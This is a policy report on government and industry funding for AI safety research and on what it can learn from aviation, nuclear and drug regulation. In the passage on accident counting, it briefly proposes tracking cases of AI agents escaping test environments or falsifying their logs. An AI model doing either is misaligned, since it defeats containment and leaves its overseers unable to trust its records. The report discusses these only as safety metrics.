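| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million, plus company pledges | Announced October 2026, no period given | Using AI against biological threats | Cabinet Office |

Adding up these rows would count some money twice, since AISI probably pays its share of the Alignment Project out of its own budget. AISI also spends part of its budget on testing models for the government rather than on research.

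### How this compares with developers' spending

Developers' own spending figures are far larger. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year, or 20 times CAISSI's budget. In October 2026, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for past incidents, a rate that would use up CAISSI's annual budget within 20 days.

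These comparisons are rough because each company decides what to count as safety. A filter that blocks fraud protects the company's business as well as the public, so the company might have paid for it anyway.

Governments can't outspend developers, so what they choose to fund matters a great deal. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a policy memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon (2025) argues that companies will fix the faults their customers notice, such as a chatbot that gives bad service. They are less likely to pay for costly basic research into why models develop unexpected abilities, or for years of work on protecting models from foreign spies. It may also be unclear who is responsible for dangers that arise when many companies' agents interact.

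### How the Alignment Project works

The AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in 2025 as a £15 million fund, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. By February 2026 the fund had grown to over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and AISI had awarded the first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also support the fund, as do several charities, British research agencies and an Australian government department. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and the totals imply an average of about £450,000.

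Projects have to address one of two questions set out in the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*: how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they attempt them, or how to design systems that don't attempt them.

Recipients can also get computing power and advice. Amazon promised up to £5 million in cloud computing, and the fund offers credits for using AI models through their programming interfaces. AISI's alignment researchers help shape the projects and discuss problems with the recipients as they work. This fairly intensive contact between government and academics gives AISI an early view of results that it might pass on to developers.

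The credits have the same limits as other access through an interface. A team that needs a model's training records or inner workings would still have to study an openly available model or persuade a developer to give it access.

Pooling the money puts some distance between companies and the researchers they help fund. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the total, but researchers applied to AISI, and OpenAI can't end a project on its own by refusing to sponsor it again. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, said the field needed "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". Developers still have some presence, since the advisory board includes a Google DeepMind scientist alongside academics such as Yoshua Bengio.

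The promised second round has not opened. In February the government said the round would open that summer, and in March AISI still expected it to. By August AISI had changed its website to say it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

The first grants were less than ten months old in early December 2026, so it's too soon to judge them by their results. Many of the recipients will have spent part of that time hiring.

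### The AI Biosecurity Lab and payment in credits

The AI Biosecurity Lab will be an independent non-profit with backing of up to £300 million. Only the government's £100 million is clearly cash. OpenAI has pledged £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has pledged up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support.

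A laboratory can't pay a biologist's salary with credits. Their face value may also exceed what they cost the donor. If a company spends 40p to provide a service that it sells for £1, £200 million of credits would cost it £80 million. The credits are still valuable to a laboratory that would otherwise buy the same service, but they tie it to the donors' models even when a competitor's would work better. Google DeepMind hopes to provide access to its models too, which would give the lab more choice.

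Most of the lab's early work will use AI to detect outbreaks sooner and to develop vaccines and treatments faster. This would limit the damage from an attack or an accident but wouldn't make any model safer, so it isn't AI safety research in the usual sense. The lab's dependence on developers is also less worrying than a testing institute's would be, because it mainly uses their models and doesn't have to judge them. That dependence would create a serious conflict of interest if the lab's scientists discovered that a donor's model made a dangerous pathogen easier to build.

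### Medical grants and private patents

None of these programmes is old enough to show whether public money speeds up AI safety research. Economists have better evidence from other fields, but they had to do more than compare well-funded fields with poorly funded ones. Governments give more money to promising fields, so a simple comparison would credit the money with progress that would have happened without it.

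Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, 2019) avoided this problem by studying how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards medical research grants. Around 180 committees, each covering a scientific topic, score the applications. The NIH's 27 institutes and centres, most of which deal with a disease or part of the body, then fund applications in order of rank until their money runs out. An application just above the cutoff is hardly better than one just below it, so luck largely decides which one is funded.

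Azoulay and colleagues added up this luck for each research area, defined as a combination of a disease, a scientific topic and a year. They expected half of the applications within 25 places of the cutoff to win. If an area had eight such applications and six won, it received two more grants than expected. At the average grant size of $1.6 million, that is a windfall of $3.2 million unrelated to how promising the area was. As a check, they confirmed that windfalls in the previous or following year did not predict an area's funding.

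An extra $10 million led to an estimated 2.7 additional patents by private companies, or about one for every two or three grants. The estimate is imprecise, and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 5.3. A calculation that didn't rely on windfalls gave a more precise estimate of 3.6, but with a greater risk of bias. More than half of the patents concerned a different disease from the one the grant targeted.

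The benefits were slow to appear. Only a fifth of the grants from the early 1980s produced research relevant to a patent within ten years. Even after 20 years, fewer than 5% had produced research cited in a patent for an approved drug. A related study in *Science*, summarised by the American organisation SSTI, examined 365,380 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2007. About 8% led directly to patents, mostly by hospitals and universities, while 31% produced research cited in private companies' patents. Companies seem to benefit more from publicly funded scientists' publications than from their patents.

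Public research should reach companies much faster in AI safety than in drug development, because AI companies can try out a new paper within days. But they may have less reason to build on it. A drug company builds on public research because it expects to sell the result, and an AI developer can't sell a test that makes its own product look dangerous. AISI could study the effect of its funding directly if it kept applicants' scores and compared the later work of those who narrowly missed an Alignment Project grant with that of the narrow winners. With only 60 winners, the comparison would detect only a large effect.

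### Energy grants that some states topped up

Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, studied grants from the US Department of Energy to small companies. Some states add their own money when a local company wins a grant, without holding another competition. A winner in one of these states therefore gets more money than an equally good winner elsewhere, and the extra amount is unrelated to the quality of its project. The comparison works as long as states didn't adopt the policy just when their companies were about to become more inventive for other reasons.

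Myers and Lanahan compared the wording of grants and patents to find inventions in related technologies. As the National Academies explain, this let them count patents by people who had received no grant. They estimated that for every patent by a grant recipient, others who benefited from the research produced three more. About 60% of these wider benefits stayed within the United States, and many were in technologies quite different from the ones the grants targeted.

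A country that pays for safety research should expect other countries to benefit too. This is less of a drawback in AI safety than in most industries, since a model that fails in one country can do damage in another. These benefits to other countries are also a good reason to split the cost, as the Alignment Project's British, Canadian and Australian backers do.

The spread into other technologies is a bigger problem. In a summary of an earlier draft, Lanahan and Myers reported that it cost much more to produce patents in a particular technology than patents of any kind. A government trying to solve a specific safety problem may therefore have to spend more than it would estimate from average figures, and some of the benefit could go to AI capabilities instead, as it did with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Public money could then produce more safety results without helping safety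 catch up with capabilities.

### What happened when funding suddenly fell

Babina, He and colleagues, in *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), studied what researchers did when federal funding for their field fell suddenly. They followed about 18,000 people who worked on research grants at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. In 61 narrow fields, federal funding fell by at least 40% in a single year and later recovered. On average, it fell by half and returned to its old level in less than three years.

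The money came back, so the cuts probably reflected politics rather than a loss of scientific promise. Agencies sometimes have to cut a programme temporarily because Congress has reserved money for something unrelated. Babina and colleagues compared 1,300 people in the affected fields with 16,700 in fields without such cuts, and accounted for differences between universities, departments and years. The two groups had followed similar paths beforehand, which makes it more likely that the cuts caused the later differences.

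| Outcome | Change after the cut |
|---|---|
| Number of publications | About 15% lower |
| Chance of founding a high-tech start-up | About 80% lower |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | Roughly doubled |
| Private research funding, in fields that had any | 29% higher |
| Total research funding | 14% lower |

The 80% drop in start-ups means roughly two fewer founders per 1,000 researchers a year, since only about 2.3 in every 1,000 founded a high-tech company in a typical year. The fall in publications matters more for safety research, especially because most of the missing papers would have been basic research or work that others cited often.

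The additional patents tended to be less influential, and more of them belonged to companies. Over 40% of the researchers' company-owned patents belonged to the company that had funded the research, compared with 1.6% if the matches had been random. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish or commercialise their results, whereas the industry contracts that Babina and colleagues examined gave the sponsor broad rights. A company that pays for safety research on these terms could keep a useful safeguard from its competitors.

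The publication data cover only biomedical journals, so the 15% figure may not hold for computer science, where researchers can often do low-cost research while they look for new funding.

### Crowding in and crowding out

Public research money can lead companies to spend more on research, which is called crowding in, or replace what they would have spent anyway, which is called crowding out. In 2004 the American government cut the defence research agency DARPA's funding for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million. One of its reasons was that companies were paying for more university research, so it was assuming that company money could replace public money.

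The medical evidence suggests that public grants crowd in private research. Azoulay and colleagues counted all private patents in areas related to the grants, including those that didn't cite NIH research. The total rose, whereas it would have stayed the same if the grants had merely replaced companies' own work. Dyevre (2024) also found large positive effects of public research on private companies. He found that patents from public research were more than twice as likely as those from private research to build on scientific publications, and that small companies cited them especially often.

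The study of funding cuts found that private money rose when public money fell. This and the finding by Azoulay and colleagues can both be true, because Babina and colleagues measured what companies paid universities, while Azoulay and colleagues measured what companies invented themselves. A company may choose not to sponsor a laboratory that already has a government grant, and then do more research of its own because that laboratory published something useful.

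The replacement was also small. The average researcher in the study got 80% of her funding from the federal government and 13% from private sources. A 29% rise in private funding would add only about 4% to her original budget.

The Alignment Project appears to have crowded in other funding, since it grew by £12 million after its launch and nearly half of the increase came from OpenAI. However, OpenAI might have given the same amount directly to outside researchers if the fund had not existed. The company said its contribution complements its internal alignment work, but it would probably say this even if it would have given the money anyway. Comparing its total spending on outside safety grants before and after it joined would give much better evidence.

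Government testing could crowd out safety work in a less visible way. A developer that can count on AISI to test its models for free might employ fewer testers of its own. To detect this, researchers would need to know the size of each developer's safety team over several years and what AISI did for that developer.

Full crowding out seems unlikely. The medical study found no sign of it, and companies have little commercial reason to pay for much of the research that AISI funds. It's harder to say whether public money draws in a lot of extra private money, because the best evidence comes from an industry where products must be safe and effective to be sold.

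### Whether the money has to be steady

Suppose one government spends £10 million a year on safety research for six years. Another spends the same £60 million, but cuts the budget to £5 million in the third year and makes up for it with £15 million in the sixth. If only the total matters, both should get about the same amount of research.

Babina and colleagues' findings suggest that the second government would get less. Funding in the fields they studied recovered within three years, but the effects on researchers lasted. Restoring a budget can't easily bring back a postgraduate who has left or a team that has broken up. All of the effects came from researchers who hadn't recently won a grant when the cut came. Those with new grants could wait for funding to recover.

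The affected fields also received less money overall, though, so the study doesn't fully separate the effect of the interruption from the effect of the smaller total. Babina and colleagues found that sudden increases had roughly the opposite effects, although they measured these less precisely, so the extra £5 million in the sixth year might repair some of the damage.

Longer grants with staggered end dates would protect more researchers from a bad year for funding. The Alignment Project awarded all its grants in one round, so many of its researchers will be looking for new money at about the same time. If employing a researcher costs £75,000 a year, an average grant pays for a team of three for two years. With no second round expected, the team's members have good reason to start applying for other jobs before the work is finished.

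Many of these jobs will be at AI companies. *The Color of Money*, an earlier version of the study by Babina, He and colleagues, found that researchers with a larger share of federal funding were more likely to stay in universities and less likely to join established companies. A safety researcher who moves to a developer takes her methods with her, so the field doesn't lose her, but she may no longer be free to publish her results or criticise her employer.

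CAISSI's turnover of directors and halt to publication in 2026 showed that an agency's work can be interrupted even when its budget is intact. CAISSI's funding of $10 million a year is also so small that losing a few experienced people could halt a whole line of research. Steady funding would not have prevented a political decision to dismiss a director, but a larger staff might have coped better with the consequences.

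Kraprayoon recommends that Congress establish a fellowship for AI security researchers by name in law and give it dedicated money, so that it could survive changes of personnel. Officials find it harder to end a programme named in law than one that exists only in an agency's plans. The Alignment Project had no such protection, and its second round disappeared in the same year that AISI received a large budget increase. Judging whether public support is sustained therefore requires looking at particular grants and teams as well as an institute's total budget.

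### Whether people, access or computing power is scarcer

Extra money speeds up research only if it can buy whatever is in short supply. Babina and colleagues mention an older argument by the economist Austan Goolsbee that the supply of researchers responds slowly to demand. If a field has a fixed number of qualified people, a budget that grows by 20% may raise their pay by 20% without producing any more research. Government institutes and developers are competing for the same few specialists. AISI has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which shows that a government can attract them. But hiring someone who already worked on safety at a developer doesn't increase the total number of safety researchers.

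Over several years, money can also increase the number of researchers. Kraprayoon's proposed fellowship would support doctoral students and early-career scientists, and recruit other researchers for fixed terms to hand out small, fast grants. It would cost about $40 million a year including the grants, four times CAISSI's budget, or it could begin as a $5–10 million pilot. A shortage of talent is therefore a weak argument against public funding. Since a doctorate takes years, the shortage is a good reason to start funding early and keep it steady.

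Money often can't buy access. AISI's much larger budget did not get it the access that American bodies had to Anthropic's newest model in September 2026. Kraprayoon suggests that governments offer something in exchange. In the proposed consortium, companies would contribute access to models and computing credits, and publicly funded researchers would work on problems that the companies face. The companies would keep the commercial rights to the results. This could well get researchers access, but also give developers more say over the research.

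Computing power is probably the easiest shortage to relieve, since a company can provide credits immediately and at less than their market price. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI, which few universities could have paid for. Some research, such as the studies of how AI affects people, needs little computing power. Researchers rated time and money as the biggest barriers to those studies.

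Money is therefore often the tightest limit on studies with human participants, while access is the tightest limit on tests of unreleased models. A government that can't secure access could still fund more work on open-weight models, since the best of these were only a few months behind closed models in AISI's hacking tests.

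## Long-run evidence from aviation, nuclear power and medicines

The institutes, testing agreements and grant programmes in AI safety are too new for anyone to count the accidents they have prevented. Aviation, nuclear power and medicines have had comparable arrangements for more than 30 years. In all three, people can count at least some bad outcomes, such as crashes, emergency reactor shutdowns and drugs that turn out to be dangerous.

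### Why pilots report their mistakes to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport in Virginia hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

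The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, decided to collect and share reports of such near misses. It realised that its power to punish pilots "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using" the scheme, as quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA, which has no such power, has therefore run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

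A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller who reports an incident to NASA writes their name on a separate strip of the form. NASA stamps the strip, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. Its analysts then remove anything else that could identify the people involved. The FAA has promised not to ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone, unless they describe a crime or an accident. NASA passes those reports on with the names included.

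Reporting also gives limited protection if the FAA learns of a violation some other way. Under the terms in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was accidental.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unfit to fly.
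- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month at first. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists 106,087 reports for 2023, or 8,841 a month, and the monthly figure now usually exceeds 10,000. From more than 2.3 million reports, NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a hazard, or roughly one alert for every 280 reports. Most reports therefore don't lead to their own alert, but researchers can still find patterns in them.

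Reading so many reports is expensive. In an older article, InvestigateWest reported that a team of about 10 part-time experts looked at every report within three days but fully processed only 20%. Full processing meant contacting the sender, writing a summary and adding it to the public database. The system's director said her funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports kept reaching new highs.

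NASA can name changes that the reports helped bring about, including the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans unnecessary conversation at critical points in a flight. But it accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The growth in reports doesn't show this either, because it could come from more flights or easier forms as well as greater trust.

### How airlines and the FAA chose what to fix

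The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), formed in 1997, brings the FAA together with airlines, pilots' unions and manufacturers, including the rivals Boeing and Airbus. Members make decisions by consensus and commit to them voluntarily. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) explains that analysts look for emerging dangers in data pooled from the operators of 99% of American airline flights. CAST then develops fixes, airlines adopt them, and the analysts use the same data to check whether the fixes worked.

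Terrain warnings, which sound when an aircraft gets too close to the ground, show how this works. They had almost eliminated one kind of crash, but voluntary reports revealed that they sometimes sounded when there was no danger, and that pilots were starting to ignore them. The analysts worked out what triggered the false alarms, CAST developed two fixes, and reports of false alarms fell. A single airline would have found it harder to tell a general fault from a few odd flights.

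The FAA still puts some pressure on airlines that volunteer. Its inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks that CAST identified, and can watch an airline more closely if it hasn't. The FAA can also take away an airline's right to fly.

The risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* attributes the fall to CAST's fixes, but the FAA also credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities. Flying was getting safer well before CAST existed. Werfelman (2024) describes a study that found the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight had roughly halved every decade for five decades.

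If the American risk had followed that trend, it would have fallen from 100 to 50 over the decade. It fell to 17, about two-thirds lower than the trend. CAST may deserve much of the credit for the difference, but the comparison is rough because the two figures may not measure the same flights in the same way. Serious accidents are also rare enough for chance to matter. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents that killed someone or destroyed an aircraft over 23 years, fewer than three a year. The terrain warnings are probably better evidence for collaboration than the 83% fall, because they connect a specific fault to its repair.

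### Boeing's role in certifying the 737 MAX

The FAA also worked closely with Boeing on certifying new aircraft, with much worse results. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor activated MCAS, new flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees check on its behalf that a design meets the rules. They know the aircraft better than an outsider could, but the manufacturer still employs them. House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, describes information that these employees had and the FAA did not:

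- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four authorised employees who knew of the test told the FAA.
- In 2013 one of them agreed to a plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have led to more certification work and pilot training.
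- In 2016 another raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, both of which contributed to the crashes. The FAA did not hear about them.

Boeing surveyed its authorised employees that year. Of those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts. In 2016, FAA officials let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual without knowing that Boeing had approved a more powerful version hours earlier. The committee called this regulatory capture. Government auditors also concluded that Boeing's arrangement did "not ensure ODA personnel [the authorised employees] are adequately independent", as quoted in Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

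Not all of these lapses broke a rule. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, which the committee took as evidence that the system itself was flawed. The committee also blamed the commercial pressure on Boeing to compete quickly with a new Airbus model. The FAA's own engineers might not have found the fault even if they had done all the work, but they would have had less reason to keep quiet about a test that took 10 seconds.

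One part of the story resembles the 1974 crash. The day before the first 737 MAX crash, MCAS activated on the same aircraft, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches would stop it. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next day's crew didn't know about them.

### Peer review in nuclear power

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of it *Hostages of Each Other*, because the companies believed that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry. Even the best-run company therefore had a reason to worry about safety at poorly run plants.

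INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team, which includes staff from other companies, watches people at work, compares what it sees with the industry's best practice and rates the plant. INPO reports the results to the company's chief executive but not to the public. Executives also learn how their plants compare with others, which embarrasses those near the bottom. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so poor ratings can also cost companies money.

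The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can fine a company or close a plant, but INPO can't. Rees describes how INPO's peer pressure worked much better at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after the commission had used its power. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticisms to the company's board, and senior executives soon left.

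INPO also gives the commission reports on safety incidents, on condition that it keeps them confidential. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued to obtain them and lost in 1992. The appeals court held that information a company gives the government voluntarily can stay secret if the company wouldn't normally publish it. The decision made companies more willing to share information with the regulator, but left outside researchers unable to check the reports.

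American reactors improved after 1979. Their output rose from less than 60% of the maximum possible in 1980 to around 90% by the early 2000s. Automatic emergency shutdowns, which usually mean something has gone wrong, fell from about seven a year at a typical reactor to less than one.

It's hard to say how much of this INPO achieved, because it reviewed every American plant, so there are no unreviewed plants to compare them with. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that moving reactors into competitive electricity markets and grouping them under fewer owners raised their output by about 10%.

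Both INPO and the commission missed a serious fault at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers found that leaking acid had, over several years, eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The commission had the legal power to shut the plant, and its staff had wanted it closed for an inspection by the end of 2001, but they agreed to let it run until February 2002. The commission's inspector general concluded that the cost to the company had strongly influenced that decision, though the commission's chairman disputed this.

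### Company fees and faster drug reviews

Medicines offer the most direct evidence on whether industry money speeds up a public body's work. Since 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, has charged drug companies fees and used the money to employ more reviewers. The fee for a full application is now more than $4 million. In return, the FDA aims to decide on most standard applications within about ten months and urgent ones within six. Companies pay whether or not the FDA approves the drug, but their fees cover well over half the cost of its drug reviews.

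Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Industry funding of the FDA*, attributed about two-thirds of the fall in approval times to the fees, after allowing for the existing trend towards faster reviews. They found no significant change in the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to new drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs caused the loss of at most 56,000, even on very pessimistic assumptions.

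Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a review deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the first group. The estimate was very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8), and FDA staff disputed the data. In a broader 2012 analysis, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

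Reviewers may leave the most difficult drugs until last, which would explain some of the difference. But if the deadlines cause the difference, funding reviews through taxes would not help while the deadlines remained. Frontier AI testers may face the same danger when they get a model only days before its launch, as AISI seems to have done with GPT-6 Astra. A tester who finds something odd on the last day has to choose between delaying the release and accepting an incomplete answer.

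The drug studies also show that the fees mostly shortened the wait for a decision, without making it quicker to discover why a drug caused harm.

### How sponsorship affects reported results

Companies also pay for much of the research that regulators and doctors rely on. Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical studies, compared company-sponsored studies with others in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017). Studies sponsored by the manufacturer of a drug or device were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that it worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 other studies reported that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would.

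Standard checks of research quality did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies scored about as well as the others, and better on blinding (keeping patients and researchers from knowing who gets which treatment). Lundh and colleagues concluded that the bias comes from factors these checks miss. For example, a sponsor can compare its drug with a weak alternative or publish only favorable results.

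AI evaluators could run every test correctly and still give a flattering picture if the developer had chosen the questions. This is a risk for Apollo, which agreed its four claims with OpenAI. Medicine's main remedy has been to make researchers register a trial and the main outcomes it will measure before it begins, so that readers can notice if researchers leave out an unwelcome result. AI evaluators could similarly publish their questions before they start.

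Tobacco is a much worse case. Bommasani and colleagues describe how cigarette companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while the companies paid for public statements emphasising doubt and supported organisations calling for more studies. More research money therefore helped to delay action. Bommasani and colleagues say they don't assume AI companies have the same motives.

### A neutral holder of the data

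The aviation system depends on reports going to someone other than the regulator. AISI could play a similar role in Britain, because it has technical staff and no power to punish. This is a good argument for the Commons committee's plan to keep AISI separate from a new regulator. In New York, by contrast, developers will report incidents to an office inside the state's financial regulator.

NASA's neutrality would be hard to copy for AI in the United States. CAISI has the expertise, but it has moved closer to the White House. Anonymity would also be difficult because there are so few frontier developers, whereas NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands.

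The companies that INPO reviews also own it, so it isn't neutral in the same sense. They trust it with embarrassing information partly because it keeps that information from the public. This secrecy may help the industry fix its own problems, but it does little for independent researchers.

### Protection for the people who report

Aviation protects individuals who report safety problems, while the new AI laws mostly place duties on companies. An engineer at an AI company who notices a fault usually has to persuade her managers to report it. The dismissals at OpenAI, whatever the reasons for them, are unlikely to encourage her to report it outside the company herself. A system like NASA's for aviation safety reports would let her send a report directly.

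The FAA's promise protects a pilot from the regulator, but an AI engineer may be more afraid of her employer. Perhaps only a dozen people know about a problem in a training run, so removing her name from a report might not hide her identity. She would need both confidentiality and legal protection against dismissal.

A duty to report doesn't solve this on its own. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even where reporting is compulsory, as with bad reactions to vaccines. They recommend compulsory reporting by developers alongside voluntary reporting by users.

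### A regulator that can act alone

The case of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant suggests that voluntary pressure works best when a regulator can step in. The EU's AI Office can do so, but the British and American testing institutes can't.

A regulator also needs enough knowledge to recognise when to act. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but it didn't fully understand MCAS. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, when China, the EU and Canada had already done so. An AI regulator that relied on developers' staff for technical judgement could have the same problem. Embedded evaluators from outside the company reduce this risk, provided they can tell the regulator what they find.

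### Accidents that people can count

Researchers can calculate a crash rate for airliners because they know how many crash and how many flights take off. AI has no reliable count of incidents and no agreed unit to divide them by. A million short chatbot conversations, for example, are not equivalent to a million hours of work by agents with access to company servers.

Nuclear power is a closer comparison for the most serious AI risks, because meltdowns are too rare to count usefully. The industry instead counts emergency shutdowns and other early signs of trouble. AI companies could similarly count the times agents escape a test environment or falsify their logs. But a reactor may run for 40 years with much the same design, while AI developers replace their models within months. By the time researchers had enough data to tell whether a fix worked, few people might still be using the model.

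### Competitors with little to lose from sharing

An airline reveals little that its competitors could use when it reports a misleading terrain warning. They fly similar aircraft, and passengers choose between airlines mostly on price and timetable. Many of the electricity companies that founded INPO had regional monopolies, so they barely competed. Frontier AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, and an account of a fault in training could show competitors how a company trains its models.

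Competition can limit cooperation even in an industry with a strong record of sharing safety information. Boeing worked with Airbus and the FAA through CAST while keeping quiet about a fault in the aircraft it was relying on to compete with Airbus.

AI developers also have reasons to fear a disaster at a rival, much as electricity companies did after Three Mile Island. Unlike those companies, a developer might gain the rival's customers. Bommasani and colleagues expect incident reporting to work best for risks that both companies and regulators want to reduce. A trick that defeats every developer's safeguards is probably one such risk, because no company benefits if its competitors remain vulnerable to criminals. A company has much less reason to disclose that its newest model needs another three months of safety work.
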